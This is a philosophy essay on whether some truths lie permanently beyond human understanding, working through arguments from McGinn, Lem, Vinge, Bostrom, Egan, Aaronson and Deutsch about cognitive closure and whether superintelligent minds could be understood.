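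The person in this example could learn to count to 150, so the example doesn't show that an answer could be *permanently* beyond someone who understands the question. Demircioglu's other example, a colour-blind person who asks what it is like to see red, avoids this problem because no amount of teaching would supply the answer. But that person lacks an experience, and if Lewis and Nemirow are right, an experience isn't a fact that anyone could state in an answer.

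### Linguistic and non-linguistic closure

Demircioglu's main reply to Dennett and Kriegel is that animals can be closed to things for two reasons. A dog can't think that today is Tuesday, presumably because it has no language in which to ask what day it is. Demircioglu calls this *linguistic* closure. Dogs also can't see the difference between red and green, but this closure is *non-linguistic*, because language wouldn't help them. Dogs do know many smells, though, without being able to ask questions about any of them.

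Some of the limits on animals have nothing to do with language, so having a language does not exempt us from those kinds of limits. Demircioglu concludes that the analogy survives. He doesn't claim to have shown that consciousness is closed to us, and he says it is unclear whether McGinn's closure to P would be linguistic or non-linguistic.

His reply succeeds against the claim that language makes humans a complete exception. However, his example of non-linguistic closure is about colour vision. A dog that could talk and go to school might learn what red light is and use a light meter to sort red objects from green ones. It still wouldn't see red, but it would have some understanding of colour. Işıkgil reports Demircioglu's suggestion that perception may be a low-level form of cognition. Even if it is, a creature may be able to understand something it can't perceive, as we understand ultraviolet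 light.

The monkey's failure to grasp electrons is more relevant to a strict tier, because it is a failure to understand. But we can't tell how much of it is due to the monkey's lack of language. To find out, we would need a creature that has language and understands the question but never understands the answer, despite having time and good teachers. People with severe dyscalculia may come closest. They can speak fluently and understand a question about a sum, yet struggle with simple arithmetic after years of lessons. Language alone is evidently not enough for everyone to understand every subject. But most people don't have this difficulty, so it is not evidence of a limit on humans in general.

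The analogy with other species gives us a reason to take human limits seriously, since it would be surprising if evolution had produced many species with limited minds and one that could understand everything. But the analogy doesn't show where our limits are, or whether any other mind lacks them.

### Two meanings of "understanding"

Vlerick and Boudry accept for the sake of argument that the true theory of consciousness will never make intuitive sense to us. They deny that this would stop us from discovering it. They build on their distinction between having a true theory and feeling that one understands it. *Representational* closure would deny us the theory and *psychological* closure only the feeling, so there are four possible combinations:

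| Can we have the true theory? | Does the theory we accept make intuitive sense? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The heart pumps blood around the body |
| Yes | No | A particle can be in two places at once |
| No | Yes | An immaterial soul moves the body, if McGinn is right that the true theory is beyond us |
| No | No | Consciousness, for someone who accepts McGinn's view |

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn overlooks the second row. McGinn describes how baffled we are by consciousness ("the head spins in theoretical disarray", he writes in his 1993 book) and concludes that the true theory is out of reach. They say he slides from one meaning of "understanding" to the other, and point out that he believes we have access to modern physics, although it is extremely counterintuitive.

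They add that our intuitions may have misled us about the question itself. Someone who asks how an immortal soul enters and leaves the body will never find a scientific answer, because the question assumes something false. The question of how mind emerges from matter may also rest on a false assumption.

The charge fits some of what McGinn wrote. In 1989 he asked readers to think of anything visible in the brain that would make consciousness seem less mysterious, and predicted that they would fail. Such a failure would be evidence only about what makes sense to us. But he then said that we can have a theory of something we cannot perceive, and he offered his fourth step as a separate argument that we cannot form the concept of P. This argument is open to doubt, but it concerns our ability to *represent* the true theory.

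McGinn also considered a possibility very like the second row, that we might already have the explanation and still find it baffling because we know our brains through the senses and our experiences through introspection. He rejected this because he thought that if God gave us P, we would no longer be puzzled. He gave little evidence for this prediction, and the history of quantum mechanics suggests that people can have a very successful theory and remain puzzled by it for a century.

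### Is a theory without grasp enough?

A mysterian can reply that we can write down a theory without understanding what it describes. Pavlov (2024), in *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science*, defends McGinn along these lines. Physicists can't picture curved space-time, but they can confirm by calculation and experiment that it is curved. With consciousness, we have many conflicting theories. We can represent all of them, but Pavlov thinks we lack a way to tell which is true, and that on McGinn's view an intuitive grasp would give us one.

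But intuition is an unreliable test of truth, since Ptolemy's astronomy also made sense to people. Pavlov's claim that consciousness is hard to test is stronger. Suppose visitors gave us a formula that converted a brain scan into a description of what its owner was feeling. We could check it against what people told us, and it might be right every time, but we could not check it that way for an octopus. If we knew *why* the formula worked for people, we might be able to work out whether it should also work for octopuses.

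If we had only the formula, we could model the connection between brain and experience without grasping it. Vlerick and Boudry mean more than this by representational understanding, since they require a connected set of ideas that fits the facts. But their distinction emphasizes only whether a theory is true and whether it feels right. A person can have a true theory without seeing why it is true, and can also see why it is true without any feeling of ease. For example, we can grasp why the ball in the ten-dimensional box sticks out, even though we can't picture it.

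Vlerick and Boudry are right that an unintuitive theory can be within our reach, but mysterians are right that we might have a true formula and still lack an explanation. To establish a strict tier, a mysterian would have to show that an explanation exists and that no human could ever grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have shown only that McGinn's argument for closure fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

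### How far tools can extend a fixed brain

McGinn compared our mental abilities with our physical ones. People learn to walk easily and to swim with effort, but he said flying "shouldn't even be attempted". Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes, and that Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn are all wrong to judge human abilities by what people can do unaided.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis develop this argument in *The end of science?* (2020). Instruments are the simplest case. Nobody knew about bacteria or radioactivity until microscopes and other devices made them detectable. A chemistry student can't sense acidity directly, but she can sort acids from other liquids with litmus paper. At first she learns only which liquids are acids. But chemists who sorted substances this way eventually worked out what acids have in common, so an instrument can be the first step towards understanding what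 it detects.

McGinn's later essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized* adds limits on memory and attention to his list, along with sentences too long to understand. People already overcome many of these limits with writing and mathematical notation. McGinn would say that consciousness is different because we lack the right kind of concept, so more memory would not help. Vlerick answers that tools also change how we reason, as coordinates did when they let mathematicians work with spaces that nobody could picture.

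McGinn later gave a reason to think that tools can't change our reasoning enough. He proposes that humans understand anything complex by breaking it into simple parts and finding the rules for combining them. We understand a sentence through its words and grammar, and a solid object through its atoms and the forces between them. He thinks that consciousness is not built up from brain cells in this way, so this way of thinking will never explain it. Vlerick doubts that all science follows this pattern, and gives economics and epidemiology as examples of sciences that rely on statistics instead. Even if McGinn's account describes all our science so far, we can't infer that it will describe science done with tools not yet invented.

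Metaphor can help with theories that resist intuition. According to Pavlov, Boudry and his colleagues point out that physicists explain events inside the atom by comparing them with everyday situations. Similarly, teachers often compare electricity to water in a pipe. Voltage corresponds to pressure and current to the rate of flow, so students can see why a higher voltage drives a larger current. The comparison fails when the pipe is cut, because water spills out of a cut pipe but current stops in a cut wire. Students learn this from experiments and equations, so the metaphor is useful only alongside other tools. A metaphor for consciousness would be hard to correct in this way until we had a theory we could test.

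Pavlov discusses one such metaphor, which compares the mind to a computer program. A program is not simply the sum of the electrical events in a machine, but people understand and write programs every day. Pavlov thinks this may seriously threaten McGinn's claim about parts and rules. McGinn could answer that a program is made of parts, because it consists of instructions that combine according to rules. The example would then show only that the parts need not be physical objects.

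### Understanding together

Science also depends on people collaborating with their contemporaries and building on the work of earlier generations. Pavlov objects that if every member of a team is closed to the same truth, working together won't help any of them understand it. A research institute has no mind of its own that could understand what its members can't.

This is a good objection when each researcher understands only part of the result and nobody can put the parts together. But a team can also find an explanation that one person can learn. Students learn general relativity in a course, for example, although none of them could have discovered it alone. Pavlov assumes from the start that his team's members are closed to the truth they are looking for, which is what Boudry and his colleagues dispute.

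Boudry and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that people can combine these tools in endlessly many ways. They therefore say that anyone who calls something a mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us any closer to solving it. This demand is reasonable because a claim that something is permanently beyond us has to hold for future tools too. Nobody in Aristotle's time could have predicted the telescope or calculus.

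However, getting *closer* to a solution is a low standard. We have already learned a lot from brain scanners about which parts of the brain are active during which experiences, and McGinn could accept that we will keep learning such things forever without finding P. Even if mysterians can't show that every possible tool would fail, it doesn't follow that some tool would succeed. Vlerick and Boudry (2018), in *The end of inquiry?*, conclude that there is "no good reason to suspect the existence of an outer wall" around human understanding. Their argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown where such a wall would be.

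An endless supply of combinations can still leave things out, just as Hofweber's integers never include ½. Similarly, on Chomsky's view, a child who has learned English can produce endlessly many sentences, but there may be languages that no child could learn. Human tools might also leave things out if they all shared a limitation. One possible limitation is that people can benefit from a tool's results only if a human brain can eventually make sense of them. But we don't know that this excludes anything important, because notation and teaching change what a brain can make sense of.

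Vlerick and Boudry ask whether the end of science would feel like hitting a brick wall or like slowly getting bogged down in a swamp. In a swamp, each new discovery would take more people, equipment and years than the last. Science might halt even if no particular truth were closed to us, and a better tool could always restart it. McGinn's argument requires a wall, which would stop us whatever tools we had.

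Pavlov reports that even McGinn thinks we might solve the problem of consciousness if we changed the brain enough to alter the human intellect radically. By McGinn's definition, people altered in this way might have a new type of mind, and the problem would remain closed to minds of the old type.

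## The case for a tier above humans: Lem, Vinge and Bostrom

Other writers have imagined minds that change themselves as radically as McGinn suggested, and have asked how much of such a mind the rest of us could still understand.

### Lem's zones of silence

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem gave the fullest early account of tiers in *Golem XIV*, a work of fiction about a supercomputer that gives up its military work and lectures to scientists. In *Lecture XLIII* (1981), Golem describes itself and the minds above it.

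Golem gives the human brain the value zero and other animals' brains negative values. It then imagines someone steadily enlarging a human brain. In the English version in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, the brain reaches an IQ of 200, then 300, then 400 before entering a "zone of silence". There, growth paralyses it, because it is too big to work as it used to but has not yet been reorganised to work in a new way. If it emerges, it is a different kind of mind, with more zones above it.

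Evolution cannot take a species through a zone, because an animal with a paralysed brain would die. A mind can cross only by rebuilding itself. Golem did this by splitting in two, so that one part could rebuild the other, but it could not know beforehand whether it would survive. Its predecessor, Golem XIII, got stuck and disintegrated. Golem had prepared a rescue program in case the same thing happened to it, but later found that the program could not have worked.

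Golem is one zone above humans and can still lecture to them, although it compares explaining how it thinks to a man telling an amoeba about his body. Another computer, Honest Annie, is one zone above Golem, and humans can hear nothing from her. Golem finds it about as hard to communicate with her as with humans. So in Lem's story, as among Aquinas's angels, neighbouring ranks can communicate, but with difficulty. Each zone also has several ways through, which lead to different kinds of mind, and some of those minds can never rise further.

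Golem argues that natural selection keeps only what works at each stage, so it can't reach a design if every route to that design passes through stages that fail. Some possible brains may well be unreachable in this way. But that would show only that evolution could not build them, and people understand many things that evolution could not build, such as jet engines.

Golem also argues, by analogy with Gödel's theorem, that a mind can describe itself only at its own level, so planning its next ascent always takes richer means than it has. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply this, because it limits what we can prove, not what we can understand. Programmers have also written chess programs that play far better than they do, though they couldn't plan those games themselves.

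The rest of Golem's argument is supposition. Golem admits it doesn't know why the obstacles to growth come in layers instead of being spread evenly. If they were spread evenly, minds would improve gradually and there would be no obvious point at which understanding stopped. To show how far apart the levels are, Golem simply asks its audience to compare their outlook with that of lemurs and monkeys. Golem also doesn't always speak for Lem, who wrote that he shared many of its views on the accidental creation of humans, but not its view that human emotions are redundant.

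### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology would create minds greater than ours within thirty years. They might be computers, networks together with their users, people closely linked to machines, or people with biologically improved brains. These minds would then create still greater ones in less and less time. Vinge called this the Singularity, a mathematical term for a place where a simple model breaks down.

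Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now found that even careful extrapolation soon led to the unknowable. He expected such a great change mainly because of an analogy with other animals, which can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection would. Humans can work thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

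Vinge did not think that speed alone would be enough. He used *weak superhumanity* to mean a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times our speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, but an ordinary person with enough time could have any of its thoughts. *Strong superhumanity* would be something more, although Vinge found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

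### The discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought people talked about the Singularity without examining it closely. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on a public mailing list.

Vinge had compared humans among greater minds to goldfish among humans. In his own comment, Hanson doubted that each creature is baffled by any creature much cleverer than itself. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, whereas humans have general language and already know a good deal about how different minds work. If understanding a new kind of mind required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think nobody could explain them to us. He also pointed out that groups already understand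 things that no single member does. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued from computational universality that a greater mind would differ from ours only in speed and memory.

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still had the intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he now defended a milder claim, that they would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson found this claim hard to object to and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim could be true even if there is no strict tier, since progress could be much harder to understand without being permanently beyond us.

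Vinge also said he had come to take a less dramatic picture of superhuman minds more seriously. People are conscious of only a small part of their own thinking, and their ideas often come from processes they know nothing about. A superhuman might have a conscious mind not much deeper than a person's, but far richer unconscious processes supplying it with ideas. To us it would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition. On this picture, its conscious mind, like ours, might not know how it reached its best ideas. We could not have had those ideas ourselves, but we might understand them once it told us.

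In the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), one contributor prefers to call the Singularity a horizon, because people who improved their own minds would see further as they approached it. Vinge accepts that it would look that way to them, but he doubts that they would still be the same people. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, but it would be odd to call the child an improved embryo. If he is right, an enhanced descendant's ability to grasp a thought would not show that *we* could grasp it.

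### Unpredictable or incomprehensible

Vinge's wall combines the claims that we cannot foresee what greater minds will do and that we could not understand what they think. Some of the other contributors denied the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought we could make some predictions fairly confidently, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He accepted that we might have no idea what it is like to be such a mind, but said we could still predict much of its behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that the laws of physics would constrain any mind, so a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light if that is physically impossible.

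The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, shows how exact a prediction can be without any knowledge of the moves. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. When *d* is 400, the power of ten is 1/10, so *E* is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, we should expect the stronger player to score about 91 points. Anyone who can use a calculator can work this out, even if they couldn't guess a single move. They do need the ratings, which come from earlier results, so the method is no help with a mind that has no record.

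A good player who couldn't have foreseen the moves may still understand them all afterwards.

In 1998, the computer scientist Hal Finney gave a more extreme example of successful prediction. People often say that we will be to greater minds as insects are to us, and Finney pointed out that insects predict humans fairly well in the respects that matter to them. A butterfly flees from any large animal, including some humans who would have tried to catch it. Fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans, though they presumably understand nothing about us. Useful predictions are therefore possible even across a very wide gap in understanding, so our ability to predict a greater mind would not prove that it belonged to our tier.

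Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly cognitively uncontainable* when it has strategies that an observer would not recognise as effective even if someone described them in advance. He considers this worse than being unable to predict the agent's actions. As an example, he asks how someone from the tenth century would expect people in the twentieth to cool their houses. The person might suggest moving somewhere colder, or leading a stream through the living room, but would never think of an air conditioner. Even after seeing the complete plans, the person would not expect an air conditioner to work, because it depends on facts that nobody knew at the time, such as how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure.

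This still doesn't amount to a strict tier. A tenth-century person could learn the missing physics and then understand the plans. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this because it concerns what an observer would expect without being told further background facts. He also suggests that humans are strongly uncontainable to chimpanzees, and further facts would presumably not help a chimpanzee. His notion therefore covers both observers who only lack information and those who could never use it. If a superintelligence's plan made no sense to us, we would not know at first which kind of observer we were.

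### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind might greatly exceed ours. A *speed* superintelligence, like Vinge's weak superhumanity, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation or individual. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

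Speed cannot create a strict tier, because a slower mind could catch up given enough time. Combining many minds cannot create one either if each is no better than ours, because a large enough human institution could match the group. A strict tier would have to come from a difference in quality.

Bostrom's first reason for believing in such differences is that other animals don't seem to fall short of us mainly in speed or numbers. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, yet a small, isolated band of hunter-gatherers can talk, plan and reason in ways that no elephant or ant colony can. Intensive training by humans has not given chimpanzees these abilities either.

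Bostrom's other reason comes from differences among people. Some people of normal intelligence have never been able to recognise faces, and others cannot follow a tune. He infers that our talents depend on specialised brain circuits as well as on general ability. There may then be useful talents that no human has, because nobody has the circuits for them. A different mind could have such talents without needing more computing power than a human brain.

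These cases make missing talents quite plausible, but they are weak evidence for missing understanding. A person who cannot recognise faces usually knows her friends by their voices, hair or way of walking. She understands what a face is and how other people use faces to identify someone. A person who can't hear a melody can measure the notes, study harmony and learn why a composer changed key. Both mainly lack intuition. Severe dyscalculia is closer to the missing understanding Bostrom needs for his argument, but most people don't have it.

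Bostrom also describes problems that a quality superintelligence might solve but no crowd of humans could. A team could not divide up the work, because the parts of such a problem would depend on one another in complicated ways and nobody could check a step until the whole solution was in place. His example is Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, which needed one exceptional writer rather than an office full of hacks.

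But millions of ordinary readers have understood Proust, so the example is about producing something, not understanding it. A combination lock illustrates the same difference. Someone who tries one combination per second may need 317 years to open a lock that has ten dials with ten digits each and gives no sign until every dial is right. Once someone finds the combination, a child can use it and understand why it works.

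Bostrom also suggests, more strongly, that some problems may need new concepts that are too deep or complicated for people to discover *or use*. If so, telling us the solution wouldn't help, and a mind that had those concepts would form a strict tier above us. He presents this as a possibility and gives no example. He argues mostly that human minds vary, that the range of possible minds is far wider, and that it would be surprising if we could solve every problem that those minds could.

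Bostrom also thinks that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, and that humans could solve the same problems indirectly if we ever manage to build a superintelligence. But building a machine that understands something doesn't make us understand it, any more than employing an astronomer makes a king understand astronomy.

### Urban's chimpanzees

Tim Urban of Wait But Why makes the comparison with animals more precise in a thought experiment. He imagines that the best human teachers spend a million years teaching quantum mechanics to a group of chimpanzees who live that long, hoping the chimpanzees will build a working particle accelerator by themselves. Urban is sure they never would, because a chimpanzee's brain has a ceiling. He argues that, in the same way, a species two steps above humans could do things and we would be unable to understand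 that it had done them, however hard it tried to explain.

The thought experiment gives the chimpanzees ample time and good teachers, so if they still fail, the cause must be the chimpanzees themselves. Nobody can run it, but real attempts to teach chimpanzees support Urban's prediction. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim learned about 125 signs, but Terrace concluded that he never learned to form sentences. If a chimpanzee can't follow an explanation, having a million years to learn instead of ten won't help it much.

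The inference from the chimpanzees' ceiling to a human one is much less secure. On Urban's staircase, every species has a ceiling. Hanson's view suggests a threshold instead, below which creatures can't learn from explanations and above which they can learn anything that anyone can explain. The chimpanzees would fail on either view, so their failure gives us no reason to prefer one.

We also can't judge the size of the next step by the size of the last. If we warm ice from −5 °C to 5 °C, it melts. If we warm the water by another ten degrees, it only gets warmer, but if we keep heating it, it eventually boils. Similarly, we have seen one large change between chimpanzees and humans, and we don't know whether there is another above us.

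The intellectual limits of even a known species can be hard to judge from what its members have done. Lem's Golem remarks that people as gifted as Newton or Einstein must have been born among nomadic hunters, long before there was any physics to study. A visitor watching those hunters would have had little reason to expect particle accelerators. Trying to teach chimpanzees has given us some further evidence of their limits, but we lack such evidence about our own because no higher species has tried to teach us.

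Urban also goes too far when he says we would not understand *that* the higher species had done something. For thousands of years before anyone knew about nuclear fusion, people saw the sun shine and wondered why. A chimpanzee living beside a particle accelerator would probably never wonder what it was for. Humans living beside a machine built by a higher species might fail to understand it, but they would very likely notice it and ask questions about it.

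### Wolpert on language and mathematics

Hanson treated general language as what puts humans over a threshold. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert suggests that language may instead show where our limits are. We write our sentences, proofs and scientific theories as finite strings of symbols from a finite set, and these seem to describe the world remarkably well. Wolpert asks whether that is a lucky coincidence, or whether we are unable to conceive of any part of reality that such strings cannot describe.

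He compares us to a paramecium, a single-celled creature that can't answer questions about the universe and doesn't even have the notion of a question. There might likewise be something beyond questions and answers that we are unable even to wonder about. This is a good reply to the claim that we can have no limits because we can ask about everything. It also weakens Dennett's objection that monkeys are not baffled by electrons, because we would not be baffled either if we were missing something in the way a paramecium is missing questions.

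Finite strings can still describe infinite things. A short formula can describe an infinite series, and a page of calculus can describe every point on a curve. There are more real numbers than finite strings to name them, but, as with the undescribed properties of neural networks, this limits every mind that uses finite descriptions. A mind could escape the limit only by thinking without them, for example by taking in an infinitely long string at once. Physicists have good reason to think that a brain or machine of limited size and energy can have only finitely many distinguishable states, and so could not do this. If they are right, the limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to us, so it does not separate a higher tier from ours.

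This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with the paramecium, which doesn't depend on finite strings. But the comparison only gives us a reason not to be overconfident, because we would find no sign of a missing notion whether or not we lacked one.

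## The reply from universality: Egan, Aaronson and Deutsch

The novelist Greg Egan thinks that humans, unlike paramecia, have crossed a threshold, and that no other mind can understand anything we could never come to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the physicist David Deutsch hold similar views. All three appeal to computational universality, Turing's discovery that one simple machine can emulate all the others.

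### Egan's threshold

The philosopher Russell Blackford interviewed Egan in 2008 and posted part of the conversation as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford asked about the blows science has dealt to human self-importance since Copernicus. Egan thought this process had a limit, because humans are now on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

Egan compared two of his computers, an Amiga from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. If he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, the Amiga could do anything the iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. Egan suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know far more, but they would use the same general-purpose tools. With enough patience and "a very large notebook", he believed, we could understand whatever they told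 us.

In another part of the conversation, published in *Aurealis interview 2009* (Blackford, 2010), Egan says that "advanced" ideas in science mostly involve fairly simple manipulations of unfamiliar things. Heisenberg's tables of numbers are a good example. To multiply two of them, we multiply the entries in a row of one by the entries in a column of the other and add up the results. A schoolchild can learn this in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to see what the multiplication has to do with electrons. So Egan's remark is truer of carrying out the manipulations than of understanding what they are for.

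It may seem suspicious that the threshold lies just below us. If there is a limit to what any mind can understand, why should reaching it take exactly the kind of brain that began farming some 12,000 years ago? Egan could answer that this is no coincidence, because culture changes much faster than brains evolve. The first species to cross the threshold would soon be discussing it, with much the same brain it had when it crossed. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle whether there is another threshold further up.

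### Aaronson's slow motion

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson doubted the date but agreed that superintelligent machines are physically possible. He had trouble believing, though, that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

He thought this belief resembled a tempting mistake about computers. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on. To check whether every opening bracket in a line has a matching closing bracket, it must keep track of how many are still open. With ten states it can distinguish at most ten counts, so it fails on lines that are nested too deeply. A Turing machine can handle any depth because it can keep the count on its tape. The mistake is to expect some further machine to be as far above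 Turing machines as they are above finite automata. Aaronson says there is no such machine, because beyond a certain point every machine can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. A person who thought ten thousand times as fast as we do would be very impressive, but we could still understand that person's history by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

Mathematicians have described more powerful machines, such as Turing's machines with oracles, so Aaronson's ceiling depends on what is physically possible. In the comments under his post, he appeals to the Church–Turing thesis. The form he needs is that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Nobody has proved this or found a process that violates it.

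In a 2012 comment on his blog, Aaronson put his view more precisely, conjecturing that for every AI that could physically exist, there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times more slowly. He added that *k* might be something like 10²⁰. One second of the AI's thought would then last about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

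Slowing a mind down also doesn't shrink its memory. If the AI had a million gigabytes of memory, its contents would fill well over a billion books. Aaronson's post mentions only speed, whereas Egan's large notebook allows for memory as well.

Aaronson said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he sees no reason to think the human brain is as intelligent as physics allows, since mundane constraints such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal have held it back. This is consistent with his conjecture, which is about what we could eventually understand, not how well or quickly we think.

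### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people *universal explainers* because he thinks they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He thinks a good explanation is hard to vary without spoiling it. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. We could replace her grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the story would account for winter just as well. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted is much harder to vary. It correctly implies that Australia has summer during Europe's winter, whereas the myth implies that both have winter at the same time.

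His case against a higher tier goes roughly like this:

1. People explain things far outside the conditions in which their brains evolved, such as how stars shine.
2. If something is still beyond us, we must lack either speed and memory or an ability of some other kind.
3. We can make up for a lack of speed and memory with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper.
4. If we lack some other ability, then part of the world makes sense only to superhumans.
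5. Believing in such a part of the world is no better than believing in the supernatural. We would have no way to choose between one story about it and another, and might as well have kept Persephone.
6. So we should conclude that people can understand whatever can be explained.

Deutsch expects the same to be true of a machine that can create explanations. It would be another universal explainer, so it would not belong to a higher tier.

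The fifth step treats what *we* can't explain as if nobody could explain it. Nagel's nine-year-olds could never understand relativity, but it isn't supernatural. If they reasoned as Deutsch does, they would wrongly conclude that they could understand everything. Deutsch could say that they are not universal explainers and we are, but then he needs some other reason to think so.

He also argues that we cannot isolate the part of the world we don't understand, because its effects would reach the part we think we understand and make our explanations there no better than myths. But an explanation can be good even if it leaves the underlying causes unexplained. Nineteenth-century chemists explained why two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen by saying that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. They didn't know what held the atoms together, but their explanation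 is still correct.

Deutsch's argument gives researchers a good reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that they would succeed. Anyone can say of any hard problem that only a higher mind could solve it, as Kant more or less did with the blade of grass, and people who believe this will stop looking for a solution.

### Does being able to compute everything mean being able to explain everything?

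Computational universality is not enough to make something a universal explainer. A cheap laptop is computationally universal, but it doesn't create explanations when it runs a spreadsheet. Deutsch agrees that a computer needs the right program to create explanations.

Universality does answer one worry, because if all thinking is computation, a greater mind can't have a special ingredient that lets it do processing we couldn't carry out with enough paper and time. But that doesn't tell us whether a human mind could make sense of the results. One commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* mentions two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, that run on the same hardware, although Rybka is about 400 Elo points stronger and would usually win. A computer's owner can replace one program with the other, but nobody can do that with a brain, and some of a brain's built-in habits may survive any amount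 of learning.

Deutsch answers that people can criticise and replace any of their ideas, including their ideas about how to think. He also argues that universality often arrives in a jump. With Roman numerals, people needed new symbols for ever larger numbers. Once they had ten digits whose value depended on their place, they could write every whole number. Human language and creativity may have extended what we can explain in a similar jump.

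With numerals, though, we can prove that the ten digits are enough to express every whole number. We can't do the same for explanations, because nobody has a general definition of all possible explanations to compare ours with. A system can also be universal for one purpose and not for another. For example, no finite string of digits, even with a decimal point, gives the exact value of √2.

### Emulating a mind without understanding it

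In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the symbols, copies out others as the book directs, and pushes back answers that a native speaker would accept as fluent. He has carried out the program without understanding a word of Chinese.

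A person who emulated a greater mind by hand could be in the same position as the man in Searle's Chinese room. Many of Searle's critics say that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, book and paper does. If they are right, emulating an alien might create something that understands the alien's thoughts, but the person doing the emulation would still not understand them, so this reply isn't enough for Egan's purposes.

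A better reply is that she doesn't have to follow the rules blindly. She can stop the emulation, change something and see what happens, or look for patterns in her notes. If the emulated mind can talk and is willing to help, she can ask it to explain a point in a thousand different ways. But once she relies on the other mind as a teacher, we are back to asking whether a human could learn everything it had to teach, the question Egan wanted universality to settle.

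The argument from emulation also seems to prove too much. A universal machine can have as few as 22 rules. Suppose a trainer got an immortal dog to follow them without mistakes. Given enough paper, the dog could run a program that does calculus, or emulate Einstein's brain, but nobody would say it therefore understood calculus or relativity. Egan's defenders can reply that people can also invent rules and reason about what those rules do. That is a real difference, but it lies in abstract reasoning. Turing's theorem is about which computations we can carry out, and there is no similar theorem about what abstract reasoners can understand.

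We don't need an imaginary dog to see the gap. Some people could learn to carry out every step of a universal machine and yet never manage to learn linear algebra, the mathematics of systems of equations such as

*x* + 2*y* = 5
2*x* + 4*y* = 10

Such a person might follow a recipe for solving a pair of equations, arrive at 0 = 0 and have no idea why. Someone who understands the subject sees that the second equation is twice the first, so both describe the same line and there is no single solution.

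Egan's supporters usually blame failures like this on poor teaching, lack of interest or a short attention span, none of which rules out being able to learn in principle. They will often be right. But if understanding requires attention, a permanently short attention span limits understanding. Perhaps some humans are below Egan's threshold and others above it. If so, the difficulties of those below it show that following rules isn't sufficient for understanding, but they don't show that anything is beyond every human's understanding.

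### Time, and ideas we cannot form

Aaronson's figure of 10²⁰ suggests a more practical objection, that nobody will ever understand a thought if doing so would take longer than the universe lasts. Yudkowsky similarly objects, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, to crediting something with what is merely implicit in it. He compares this to saying that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist". An ecosystem may in some sense be implicit in one self-copying molecule, but the ecosystem can do far more in a given time.

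Aaronson could accept all of this. A strict tier requires thoughts that we couldn't understand *however* much time we had, so a shortage of time doesn't create one. The complaint does show that his conjecture offers little comfort in practice. Still, *k* is only a guess. People also don't always need to relive a train of thought to understand it, since a student can learn in an hour what someone else took ten years to discover.

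Another difficulty is that, like Wolpert's paramecium, we wouldn't notice the absence of an idea we couldn't form. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised a version of this in the discussion in which Aaronson made his conjecture. He said that an alien intelligence we can imagine isn't completely alien, but that this doesn't show a completely alien one couldn't exist. Aaronson agreed, and said that Vinge and Egan have the same problem in their novels, because readers must be able to follow the aliens' motives.

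So never having come across an unthinkable idea is poor evidence that there are none. Deutsch would reply that it is no evidence *for* them either, and that we could defend any fantasy by calling it undetectable. He is right, but people who say only that there *might* be a higher tier don't need positive evidence, whereas Deutsch claims to know that there isn't one.

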